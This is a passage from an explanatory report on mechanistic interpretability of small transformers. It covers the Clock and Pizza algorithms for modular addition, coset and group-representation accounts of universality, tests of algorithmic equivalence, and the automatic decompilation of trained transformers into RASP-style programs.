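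The Pizza's extra factor implies that the score of the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. Distance irrelevance measures how little it does. It is the spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread among all pairs. A low value means that the difference explains most of the variation. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention 0.85. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, since Zhong and colleagues describe Pizza networks as typically below 0.4 but use 0.6 as the cutoff in another analysis.

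These measures are more useful than a good fit to a formula. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tested formulas for both algorithms on artificial scores that followed one algorithm exactly, and the wrong formula explained 81% of the variation. A high percentage is therefore weak evidence for one formula unless we also know how well the other fits. Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas on the fixed-attention network's scores, taking one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula about 75%.

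They also trained networks with attention that ranged from fixed to ordinary. Networks with freer attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks tended to learn the Pizza. One very wide network learned the Pizza even with ordinary attention. Only about a third of their successful one-layer networks placed the numbers on clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and they did not work out those algorithms in detail. Some later researchers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are really distinct in trained networks (for example, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*; McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*).

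### Inside the doubling step

The Pizza's pseudocode doubles an angle in one line. In the network, hundreds of units carry out that line, and each one can only add up its inputs and replace a negative total with zero.

Zhong and colleagues partly explained how the units double an angle. A pair of units can compute an absolute value, and |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t. But the networks they trained were less tidy. In one of them, 44 units served the first circle. The researchers wrote out the weights of all 44, calculated the combined output for every angle *t*, and found that it closely matched 8cos(2t + 2), a doubled angle with some scaling and a shift. The calculation confirms that the units double the angle, but it does not explain why those particular weights do so.

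Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* and extend it to the Clock. Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the 512 units, but not how the units turn one into the other.

Yip and colleagues studied networks with fixed attention, again mod 59 and with 512 units. In their main example, almost every unit worked mainly at one of four frequencies (12, 18, 21 or 22). Each unit had an input phase, φ, which determined the angle it responded to most strongly, and an output phase, which determined the answers it supported. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase. The units' phases were spread around the whole circle.

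Let *t* be w(a+b)/2, the angle before doubling. Apart from its weight and the length factor, a unit with phase φ adds this amount to the score of answer *c*:

max(0, cos(t + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ)

The network adds up these amounts over all the units. If there were infinitely many units with evenly spread phases, the sum would become the area under a curve, which has an exact formula:

∫ max(0, cos(t + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2t − wc) = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π.

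So the units are doing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle. The rectangle's height is the formula's value at the unit's phase, and its width comes from the size of the unit's weights.

The doubled angle comes from replacing negative numbers with zero. Cutting off the negative half of a cosine wave leaves a mixture of waves:

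max(0, cos x) = 1/π + ½ cos x + (2/3π) cos 2x − …

One of these waves has twice the original frequency. Each output phase is twice the input phase, so adding up the units preserves that wave and cancels the others.

Even a few units would give a decent estimate. For 8 + 6 on the ordinary clock, *t* is 210° and the exact area for the answer 2 is 0.67. Twelve equally weighted units, with phases 30° apart, would give 0.72.

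### How good the integration account is

Yip and colleagues first measured the error by trying every input. The difference between the sum of rectangles and the exact integral was only 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency.

They then asked how much they could guarantee from the weights alone. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so a narrow rectangle cannot be far from the curve at any point. Adding up the largest possible error for each rectangle, plus an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double, gives a bound on the total error that holds for every input. Calculating this bound takes time proportional to the number of units and doesn't require running the network on any sum. Yip and colleagues treat a check that needs little computation as a sign that one understands the units well.

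The bounds were between 48% and 70%. Anything below 100% is better than guessing that the integral is zero, so the account captures something about the weights. But the bounds are at least ten times larger than the actual errors, and they do not guarantee that the network gets any sum right. The researchers explain that they have no efficient way to calculate how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel, and they left a bound for the complete network to future work.

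They trained 150 more networks. Of the 151 in total, 100 had units whose input and output frequencies all matched, and in 78 of those the output phases were close to double the input phases at every key frequency. The account therefore fits about half of the networks well on both measures, though it may partly fit many of the others.

The integration account doesn't change the pseudocode. The Pizza algorithm would have the same steps and variables if a stored table of doubled angles replaced the units. The account does explain why the doubling line is true. It also predicts errors that the line omits, because a network with few units, or with a large gap between phases, should double some angles less accurately than others.

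### A term missing from the Pizza

Looking inside the units also revealed a mistake of omission in the algorithm. When Yip and colleagues compared their main network's scores with both formulas, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation and the Pizza formula only 86%, even though fixed attention was supposed to produce the Pizza. (The 95% fit that Nanda and colleagues reported therefore cannot show by itself that a network uses the Clock.)

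The cause was a second, weaker wave in most of the units, at twice their main frequency. It adds a positive multiple of the following term to the score:

−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c))

This term lowers the right answer's score when the two numbers are close together on the circle, where the Pizza already gives it a high score. It raises the score when the numbers are nearly opposite, where the Pizza gives a low one. The scores therefore depend less on the difference between the numbers and are more like the Clock's.

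Zhong and colleagues had found the same correction term in their own network, on a separate set of circles, but removing those circles lowered accuracy only to 99.7%. A short description of how that network gets its answers can reasonably leave the term out, but explaining its scores requires it. The term even gives the right answer for 9 + 3 on a twelve-hour clock. The numbers are 180° apart, so −cos(180°) is 1 and the term becomes cos(w(12−c)), which is highest when *c* is 0.

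## When two networks count as running the same algorithm

The extra term makes the Pizza's scores look more like the Clock's, so the two may be the same algorithm. Universality is the hypothesis that networks trained separately on one task usually end up with the same algorithm. If it is true, researchers can work out the algorithm once and apply the result to all of them, or study a small network in place of a large one. Otherwise, researchers have to investigate each network separately.

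### One algorithm for every group

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed one algorithm for a whole family of tasks, each of which is to combine two elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. When several elements are combined, it makes no difference which neighboring pair is combined first. One element, the identity, changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. Modular addition is an example. On a clock face, the identity is 12 and the inverse of 5 is 7. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, and two rearrangements are combined by doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

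The algorithm uses a representation of the group, which assigns each element a matrix (a square table of numbers) so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of the element they combine to form.

```
look up the matrices R(a) and R(b)
M = R(a) * R(b)                            (equals R(ab))
for each answer c, score[c] = trace(M * R(inverse of c))
return the c with the highest score
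```

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The last multiplication gives the identity when *c* is the right answer, and the identity has the highest trace. In modular addition, R(a) rotates the plane by the angle *wa*, and a rotation by an angle θ has trace 2 cos θ. The score is therefore 2 cos(w(a+b−c)), twice what the Clock adds at one frequency. The Clock is a special case of this algorithm, with one representation for each frequency.

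The simplest matrix for a rearrangement of five objects has a 1 wherever the column's object moves to the row's place, and 0s elsewhere. Its trace counts the objects that stay in place. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used a reduced version, the standard representation, whose trace is that count minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and an answer wrong by one swap scores 2. The network also used the sign representation, a single number that is 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number.

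Of the network's 128 hidden units, 119 used the standard representation, 7 used the sign representation, and 2 were never active. The two traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and keeping only the part they explained reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the directions in the units' activity that held the standard matrix for *ab* raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, although that matrix accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the 119 units' activity. Most of the rest reflected *a* or *b* alone, and removing it made no difference.

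Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, including the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and on two architectures. The algorithm fitted all the networks, but they used different representations. Among 50 networks trained on permutations of five objects, most used the standard and sign representations, some used others, and the number of representations per network varied. Simplicity did not explain which representations the networks learned. One alternative to the standard representation has matrices of the same size and performs better for the same total size of weights, but fewer networks learned it. The researchers call this evidence for weak universality, in which networks share a principle, and against strong universality, in which they would also share particular features and circuits.

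### Cosets instead of matrices

Stander, Yu and colleagues gave a different account of networks trained on permutations in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team found circuits based on cosets under the same training conditions, which refutes the claim that networks use the matrix algorithm for every group.

A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, and shifting all its elements by the same amount gives a coset. On a clock with 6 hours, {0, 3} is a subgroup, and its cosets are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Each coset contains the numbers that have the same remainder after division by 3. Among the 120 rearrangements of five objects, the 24 that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, and each of its cosets contains the rearrangements that move object 1 to the same position.

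A network could use these cosets to find *ab*. One unit might be active only when *ab* puts object 1 in third place, and raise the scores of the 24 answers that do the same. With 25 such units, one for each pairing of an object with a place, the score of an answer *c* would be the number of objects that *ab* and *c* put in the same place, which is 5 for the right answer.

In this example, the coset account and the matrix account are hard to tell apart. The number of objects that *ab* and *c* put in the same place equals the trace of the five-by-five matrix in the matrix algorithm. Each entry of the matrix for *ab* records a fact about a coset, such as whether object 1 goes to third place. Both accounts therefore give the same scores, and a researcher could recover the matrix from the coset units' activity. The accounts can still differ in how the units compute those facts from *a* and *b*.

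McCracken and colleagues also question the first step of the matrix algorithm. In some modular addition networks, the stored vectors contained numbers as large as 2, while the entries of a rotation matrix never exceed 1. Units that shared a frequency also had different phases. McCracken and colleagues suggest that the vectors hold scaled slices of the matrices rather than the matrices themselves.

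### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues then used cosets to explain modular addition. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, any number below the modulus can be identified from its remainders after division by those factors. For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, here {3, 10, 17, …} and {10, 23, 36, …}, and only 10 is in both. A network could do this with 20 units, one for each possible remainder. The two units for the answer's remainders would each raise the score of every number in their coset, so the right answer's score would be raised twice and every other number's at most once.

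This method is no use for addition mod 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets. Suppose a unit follows a wave of frequency *f*, which has no factor in common with *n*. Let *d* be the number for which *f* × *d* leaves remainder 1 after division by *n*. Adding *d* to a number then moves it only 1/*n* of a cycle along the wave. An approximate coset is a run of numbers separated by such steps:

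{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

One frequency in the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied was 17, with modulus 59. Since 17 × 7 = 119, which is 2 × 59 + 1, adding 7 to the input takes the wave through two full cycles and 1/59 of another. A wave that peaks at 0 with a height of 1 is therefore still at 0.99 for 7 and 52, and at 0.98 for 14 and 45. When the frequency divides the modulus, the unit responds equally to every number in a coset. With frequency 11 and modulus 66, for instance, it responds equally to numbers that have the same remainder after division by 6.

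The resulting template, which McCracken and colleagues call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, is:

```
choose some frequencies at random, in proportion to log(n)
for each frequency:
    build units that respond to different approximate cosets containing a+b
    let each unit raise the scores of the answers in its approximate coset
return the answer with the highest score
```

Zhong and colleagues' network also used frequencies 3 and 44, whose steps are 20 and 55. An answer that is wrong by 7 is next to the right one at frequency 17, so it scores 0.99 there, but it scores −0.62 at frequency 3 and 0.19 at frequency 44. With equal weights and without the Pizza's extra factor, the wrong answer's total is 0.56 and the right answer's is 3.

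McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. They assume *m* randomly chosen frequencies of equal weight, so the right answer scores *m*. They want every wrong answer to score lower by more than δm, with a probability of at least ρ. A wrong answer can come that close only if it is near a peak at nearly every frequency, and adding up the chances of this over all wrong answers gives

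m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is (8.16 + 3.22)/2.45, or about 4.6, so five random frequencies should give the right answer a lead of more than 0.5 in at least nine cases out of ten. A modulus a hundred times larger would need only about four more frequencies.

The derivation uses approximations, and McCracken and colleagues call it a heuristic. Its result also depends on the chosen values of ρ and δ. With ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.156, *m* must exceed ln *n*, which is 4.1 for *n* = 59. Trained networks may need fewer frequencies, because training does not have to choose them at random or produce such a large lead. The two main networks that Zhong and Yip studied, both trained mod 59, used three and four key frequencies.

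The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli up to several thousand. McCracken and colleagues also replaced the units' inputs with simple wave formulas in networks of up to four layers, and accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings. In transformers, the later layers needed more complicated waves than the first. Networks trained with modulus 66 favoured frequencies that gave exact cosets, as expected from the comparison with the theorem.

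But the template does not cover every network. A network with one hidden layer and no learned vectors for the numbers uses every possible frequency (29 for mod 59). Adding a layer or learned vectors reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

The definition of an approximate coset is also very loose because it sets no useful limit on the length of the run. A wave of frequency 17 is positive for 29 of the 59 numbers, and all 29 form one approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer units are active only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that any unit that follows a wave meets this condition. The more informative findings are that the units follow waves at all and that so few frequencies are enough.

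### A disc where the Clock predicts a circle

Under this template, the Clock and the Pizza can both exist as ways of carrying out the same strategy. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who are much the same team, then made the stronger claim that networks do not learn the Clock in practice, and that the networks described as Clocks use the Pizza's representation.

They studied groups of units rather than single units. For each unit, they recorded the weighted sum of its inputs, before negative values were set to zero, for all 3,481 pairs of numbers mod 59. They used a Fourier transform to find each unit's main frequency and grouped units with the same frequency. For each group, they then treated each pair of numbers as a point whose coordinates were the units' sums for that pair. These points lie in a space with many dimensions but may form a simple shape.

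Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues assume that each unit receives one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*. If the two waves have the same phase φ, the sum is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb)

The quantities in brackets are the same for every unit in the group, so two numbers determine what all the units receive, or four if the two phases are independent.

| Shape | Coordinates | Where it is expected |
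|---|---|---|
| Circle | cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b) | The Clock |
| Disc | cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb | The Pizza |
| Torus (the surface of a ring) | cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb | Units with independent phases |

The disc's coordinates are twice the Pizza's average. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 3 would be at the centre of the disc, but on the Clock's circle it would be at the same point as every other sum that equals 12. The disc is also a flattened torus, because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs gives the disc's coordinates.

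The team examined one group of units in the Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in the units' inputs, which formed a disc. The published Pizza model produced nearly the same disc, as did a plain network that added the vectors for the two numbers. A network that instead placed the two vectors side by side produced a torus.

The pattern also appeared in hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues picked units at random and found the pair of numbers that activated each one most. In networks with either fixed or learned attention, the two numbers were usually equal or close together, as they should be if the phases match. On a measure of distance between distributions, the networks with the two kinds of attention were 0.024 apart, while the plain adding network was 0.097 from one and 0.124 from the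 other. All these differences were statistically significant, so the networks are very similar but not identical.

The team's theorem alone cannot show that trained networks do not use the Clock, because it assumes that the units receive a sum of two waves, which already rules out the Clock's products. The argument therefore depends on the measurements, especially those on the published model.

Those measurements do weaken one of the strongest arguments for the Clock. Nanda and colleagues found the Clock's quantities, C and S, in the units' activity after negative values were set to zero. But Yip and colleagues showed that this step can create the doubled angle by itself, so C and S could appear there even if the units received the Pizza's disc.

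The disc does not explain why gradient symmetricity separated Zhong and colleagues' networks so clearly. One possible reason is that this measure relies on small changes to the stored vectors. If attention is learned, those changes also alter the attention weights, whereas the disc shows only what happens with the unaltered vectors. The shapes also come from recording activity without intervening on it. Two networks could form the same disc and use it differently, so swapping positions on the disc between runs would better test whether they share an algorithm.

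### Discovery or a change of grain

McCracken and colleagues compare their template with breadth-first search, which explores a maze by visiting every place one step from the start, then every place two steps away, and so on. One program may store the places it has yet to visit in a linked list and another in a queue, and their compiled code may look very different, but both perform breadth-first search.

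However, some equally small changes produce a different algorithm. If the program always takes the newest place on the list instead of the oldest, it follows one path to the end before trying another, which is depth-first search. "Breadth-first" describes the order of the visits, and this change alters that order, whereas choosing between a linked list and a queue does not.

The difference between the Clock and the Pizza can be like the choice of list or like the change of order, depending on which quantities the description includes. The template includes only the support that each frequency gives to each answer, which both algorithms have. A finer description also includes the point from which the network calculates this support. In the Pizza, this point can fall at the centre of the circle, which is why a single circle is not enough. A researcher needs the finer description to predict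 the errors this causes. The template is enough to estimate how many frequencies a network would use to add mod 5,000.

The template is therefore partly a discovery and partly a coarser description. It predicted that the number of frequencies would grow slowly with the modulus, which the descriptions of individual circuits did not. But it reconciles the Clock with the Pizza by omitting the steps where they differ. McCracken and colleagues place it at Marr's computational level, although they also call it an abstract algorithm. "Abstract algorithm" seems better, because the template specifies steps and intermediate quantities. The claim about the disc concerns the quantities that distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, so it is not a coarser description, and measurements could prove it wrong.

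Computer scientists have the same difficulty with ordinary programs. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argued in *When are two algorithms the same?* (2009) that no single definition of equivalence between programs serves every purpose, which makes it hard to define an algorithm as what all equivalent programs have in common. Someone who cares about memory use may distinguish two programs that someone who cares only about the order of steps would treat as the same.

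Equivalence also requires that if network A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with many settings between fixed and ordinary attention. If networks with neighbouring settings always counted as running the same algorithm, then so would the networks at the two ends of the range, however different they were.

Sun and Toneva prove in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that if we don't fix the level of description, any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent. At the coarsest level, the single step "give the output for this input" correctly describes both. By that standard, selection sort and merge sort would be the same algorithm, so a useful comparison must fix the level first.

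### Testing sameness without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva also propose a way to test whether two networks share an algorithm without finding out what it is. Their principle is that two algorithmic descriptions are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so the test uses a sample:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that do not matter for the task.
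2. Measure how different two networks are inside by how badly a linear map converts the activity of each into the activity of the other.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network.
4. Repeat with new variants.

The resulting score is called congruity. It is 0 if each network is always closer to its own variant, and 1 if this happens only half the time, as expected by chance, meaning the measure does not distinguish the two networks' variants.

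Sun and Toneva first tried the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Four sort the list and then check it, for instance by testing whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. One replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any count appears twice.

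Each solution was converted into a transformer, and 100 variants of it were trained, with two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting solutions and only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. The intermediate value makes sense because the sorting solutions share their first step but differ afterwards.

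Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on indirect-object identification, the task with John, Mary and the drink. Earlier studies had found that small and medium GPT-2 models use one circuit and Pythia models of all sizes use another. Sun and Toneva made the variants by replacing the output of attention heads outside the circuit with what those heads produce when the two names are swapped. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. If the test is right, researchers could study the Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply what they learn about this task to the one with 2.8 billion.

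The result for language models is less convincing than the result for the 600 networks. Models in one family share their training data and much of their design, which could make their activity similar even if their algorithms differed. A better test would include two models from one family that are known to solve a task differently. Two pairs of models from different families also had unexpectedly high congruity, for which Sun and Toneva could offer only a possible explanation.

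Researchers who use the test still have to choose a level of description. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that this level depends entirely on which changes researchers make when they create the variants. For example, a Pizza network could count as a variant of a Clock network only if researchers allowed changes to how attention combines the two numbers.

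## Programs extracted automatically from trained transformers

Sun and Toneva knew which algorithms their list-checking transformers used because they had made the networks by converting programs written in RASP. When a network has learned from examples, researchers have to work backward from the weights to a program. A method published in 2026 does this automatically for some small transformers.

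### Writing programs for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP so that people could write programs using only the kinds of step a transformer can take. A program starts with the tokens of the input and their positions, numbered from 0. One kind of step computes a new value at each position from the values already there, like the ordinary units in a transformer. The other kind moves information between positions, like an attention head. In such a step, *select* determines which positions each position reads from, and *aggregate* averages the values it finds there. Three lines are enough to reverse a text:

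```
opposite = length - 1 - indices
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==)
output   = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the text "abc", *indices* is 0, 1, 2 and *opposite* is 2, 1, 0. The second line makes position 0 read from position 2, position 1 from itself, and position 2 from position 0. The last line fetches the letters from those positions, which gives "cba".

A program like this also indicates how many layers and heads a transformer needs for the task. When Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on several such tasks, the programs helped to predict these numbers. But the networks' learned attention patterns matched the programs to varying degrees, and the match for reversal was only partial, as *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes. So a transformer that could run a program may learn to do the task in another way.

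*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights, giving researchers networks with known algorithms on which to test their methods. Going from weights back to a program is much harder. *Decompiling Tracr Transformers* proposed compiling random RASP programs to get many matching pairs of programs and weights. But compiled networks are built to match their programs, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a match. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) instead modified the transformer so that software can convert it into a readable program after it has learned from examples. Neither approach extracts a program from a standard transformer trained in the usual way.

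### Short programs and longer inputs

Many transformers do well on inputs of the lengths they saw in training but fail on longer ones. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) conjectured that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones (length generalization) if the task has a short program in a suitable version of RASP. A short program can work at every length, as the three lines above do. Later work restated the conjecture using C-RASP, a version of the language built around counting.

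This research could explain which tasks transformers generalize on, but it did not show that trained transformers run these programs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Their method rewrites a whole transformer as a program, then removes as much of the program as it can.

### An exact translation

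The programs are written in D-RASP (decompiled RASP), a new dialect. Its *select* operation gives each pair of positions a score, whereas in the original RASP a position either reads from another or does not. The *aggregate* operation then turns the scores into weights for an average, as real attention does.

The translation begins with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Every vector inside a transformer is a sum of contributions, each arriving by a specific path through the heads and layers. The translation gives each path its own variable. Where possible, it expresses that variable as a mixture of tokens or positions rather than in the coordinates of the model's vectors. For example, if a head averages over the text "abba", the variable is "half *a*, half *b*".

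For a transformer with one layer and one head, the program has 13 lines. Four lines compute attention scores between positions, based on each combination of token and position. Two compute weighted averages of tokens and of positions. One applies the layer's ordinary units. Five convert the available variables into scores for the next token, and the last adds those scores to predict it.

Layer normalization is an obstacle to exact translation. At several points, a transformer of this type subtracts the mean from a vector and divides the result by the standard deviation. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so the contributions from different paths do not stay separate. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the divisor with a negligible effect on the output. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning could make language models meet this condition with little loss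 in performance. They prove that if a transformer meets the condition exactly, the D-RASP program gives the same output as the transformer for every input.

The program can be extremely long. Suppose a transformer has four layers with four heads each, and the program starts with two variables. In each layer, each head adds one new variable for every existing one, and the ordinary units then double the total. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20,000. In the fourth layer, each head needs a line for every pair of the 2,000 variables below it, or 4 million lines. The whole program has 16,201,616 lines.

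### Pruning and simplifying

The next step is to find which lines matter. The method replaces a variable with a constant, which removes the information that variable carried about the input. A numerical gate on each connection determines whether to keep the connection or substitute the constant. Training then adjusts the gates and constants to keep the output close to the original model's with as few connections as possible. It also finds the constants that replace the divisors in layer normalization.

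To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes connections between whole heads and layers, where each connection stands for many lines. It then splits the remaining connections into individual paths and prunes those.

The lines that survive still contain tables of learned numbers. One table might give the score between every pair of 150 possible tokens. The method tries to replace each table with a simple pattern from a library of primitives, such as "the same token", "the position just before" or "every third position". The library also includes operations that could replace the ordinary units, such as "set the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0". If no primitive fits a table, the method pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the result. Much of the interpretation is still manual, since primitives replaced 34% of the tables for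 selecting positions, 30% of those for scoring the next token, and 19% of the ordinary units' operations.

Huang and colleagues count a model as decompiled if a pruned program gives the same output as the model on at least 90% of test inputs. If the answer has several tokens, all of them must match. They keep the shortest program that reaches this threshold, which they call a judgement of common sense. Later simplification can reduce the match. For one model that learned to count from one number to another, it fell from 94% to 86%. The final average across all the decompiled models was 95%.

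### Finding the most frequent letter

The shortest useful example comes from models that read a string of letters and name the most frequent one. In the notation of this report's other pseudocode, the extracted program is:

```
a1    = the share of each token among all positions so far
score = 10,000 * a1 for letters, 0 for markers
return the token with the highest score
```

Take the string "obro". The model reads a start marker, the four letters and a separator, and has to answer after the separator. The variables at that point are:

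| | o | b | r | Start marker | Separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Score | 3,333 | 1,667 | 1,667 | 0 | 0 |

In the first line, an attention head gives every position equal weight, so its average is each token's share of the positions. The second line turns these shares into scores. It has to exclude the markers because otherwise, in a string that is one letter long, the letter and the two markers would tie at one third each.

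The program does not refer to the 256 coordinates of the model's vectors. The method extracted essentially the same program from a much smaller model, with 16 coordinates, that had learned to output the more frequent of two digits. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually produced a formula for every coordinate, so they grew with the model's width, and the individual formulas had no clear meaning.

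Huang and colleagues extracted equivalent three-line programs from two models trained on the letter task. The one-layer model's exact translation has 56 lines. The four-layer model's translation has 16,201,616 lines and is exact under the assumption about layer normalization. Although this translation is a program with defined operations, a reader would learn no more from it than from the weights. The three-line version agreed with the four-layer model on nearly all test inputs, and it is readable because pruning removed everything that made no noticeable difference to the answer.

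### Copying a list without repeats

Another group of models learned to copy a list in which no number occurs twice. The program extracted from one of them works by looking up what came next:

```
a1    = the token just before each position
a2    = the token at the position where a1 equals the current token
score = a high score for a2, and a lower one for the end marker
return the token with the highest score
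```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has so far copied 14 and 23. The tokens and the values of a1 are:

| Token | Start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | Separator | 14 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | none | Start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | Separator | 14 |

The current token is the last one, 23. Only one position has 23 as its a1, and the token there is 6, so a2 is 6 and the model outputs 6 next. With 6 as the current token, the same lookup gives 9. After 9, the lookup finds only the separator, so no number gets a score and the model outputs the end marker. At the beginning of the copy, when the current token is the separator, a special rule makes the lookup select the position after the start marker, which holds 14.

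Researchers had already found this two-step lookup, called an induction head, in language models. Theorists had also proposed that a transformer would use it to copy a list with no repeated items. The extracted program supports that proposal for this model.

The program also shows why repeats are a problem. If 23 occurred twice, two positions would match, and a2 would be a mixture of the tokens that followed. In another task, single tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens could not, and the extracted programs matched on two tokens instead of one. Huang and colleagues decompiled one network at two points in its training. At step 3,300, it scored the two matches separately and added the scores. By the end of training, it instead formed a combined variable for each run of three tokens. It did the task about equally well both times, so its answers alone would not have revealed the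 change.

### How often extraction worked

The models had one, two or four layers and were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens. Huang and colleagues counted a model as length-generalizing if it was right on at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens. For each task, they chose the model that generalized best.

The experiments used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule. For each language, the model had to predict which symbols could come next at each point in a string.

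| | Length-generalizing | Decompiled | Not length-generalizing | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three failures among the algorithmic tasks were adding binary numbers, copying strings with repeats, and determining whether the number of 1s is even. Bakalova (2026) points out that all the models are transformers of similar size, yet those that generalized tended to be easier to interpret.

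Some of the successes show more than others. For correctly nested brackets up to four deep, the program is a real procedure that tallies opening and closing brackets. It allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are. But three of the nine decompiled languages need no attention. In two of them, the current symbol alone determines what may come next, and in the third, which consists of strings of 1s, the whole program is a constant.

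Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of the eight successful tasks, changing only the random seed. They decompiled all ten networks for the most-frequent-letter task and found universality only at the level of the program. After pruning, the networks had seven different sets of connections, but the final program was the same for all ten because it does not record which head or layer carries out a step.

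The same experiment found exceptions to the link between decompilation and length generalization. On a task that interleaves three strings of digits and asks for the most frequent digit in each, the method decompiled two of the ten networks, although none generalized. On copying lists without repeated pairs, all ten generalized, but the method decompiled only seven. The link is therefore a strong tendency, and it depends partly on the choice of the two 90% thresholds.

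### Programs and circuits

Researchers usually find circuits using inputs of a fixed form, such as the sentences about John, Mary and a drink. If a circuit for copying a list treated each position separately, it would need a connection from every position to the output, because the next number to copy could be anywhere in the list. A longer list would require a larger diagram. The program covers all these cases with one instruction, "find the position where a1 equals the current token".

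The program also specifies what each step does. A circuit may show that one head feeds another, but not that the first head supplies the previous token and the second uses it to find a match. A single connection between two heads can also carry several of D-RASP's variables at once, which makes the connection harder to interpret.

An extracted program differs from a circuit more in how it is described than in how it is found. Pruning is a form of circuit discovery, and Huang and colleagues adapted an existing technique for it, using the same constants at every position so that the result would not depend on particular places in the input. The connections that remain become a program when they are written as lines that treat tokens and positions as variables and describe the operations on them. The program applies to inputs of any length, but the evidence that it matches the model covers only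 inputs of up to 150 tokens.

### What a failed extraction shows

Huang and colleagues treat failed extractions as findings about the networks. They think a model that does not generalize to longer inputs probably uses heuristics for which no short program exists. They acknowledge that the method could miss a short program if its assumptions do not hold, but think this is uncommon.

The five formal languages that generalized but failed are a reason for caution, since their rules are all short. They are strings without three 0s in a row, brackets nested up to three deep, strings of *a* whose length is a multiple of four, repetitions of "abab", and strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0.

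For brackets, the method extracted similar counting programs for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12. The model for depth 3 was 100% accurate at every length tested, but the method could not replace its layer normalization with a linear version. This model probably has a comparable procedure, like the others, but it may use the division in layer normalization for part of the calculation.

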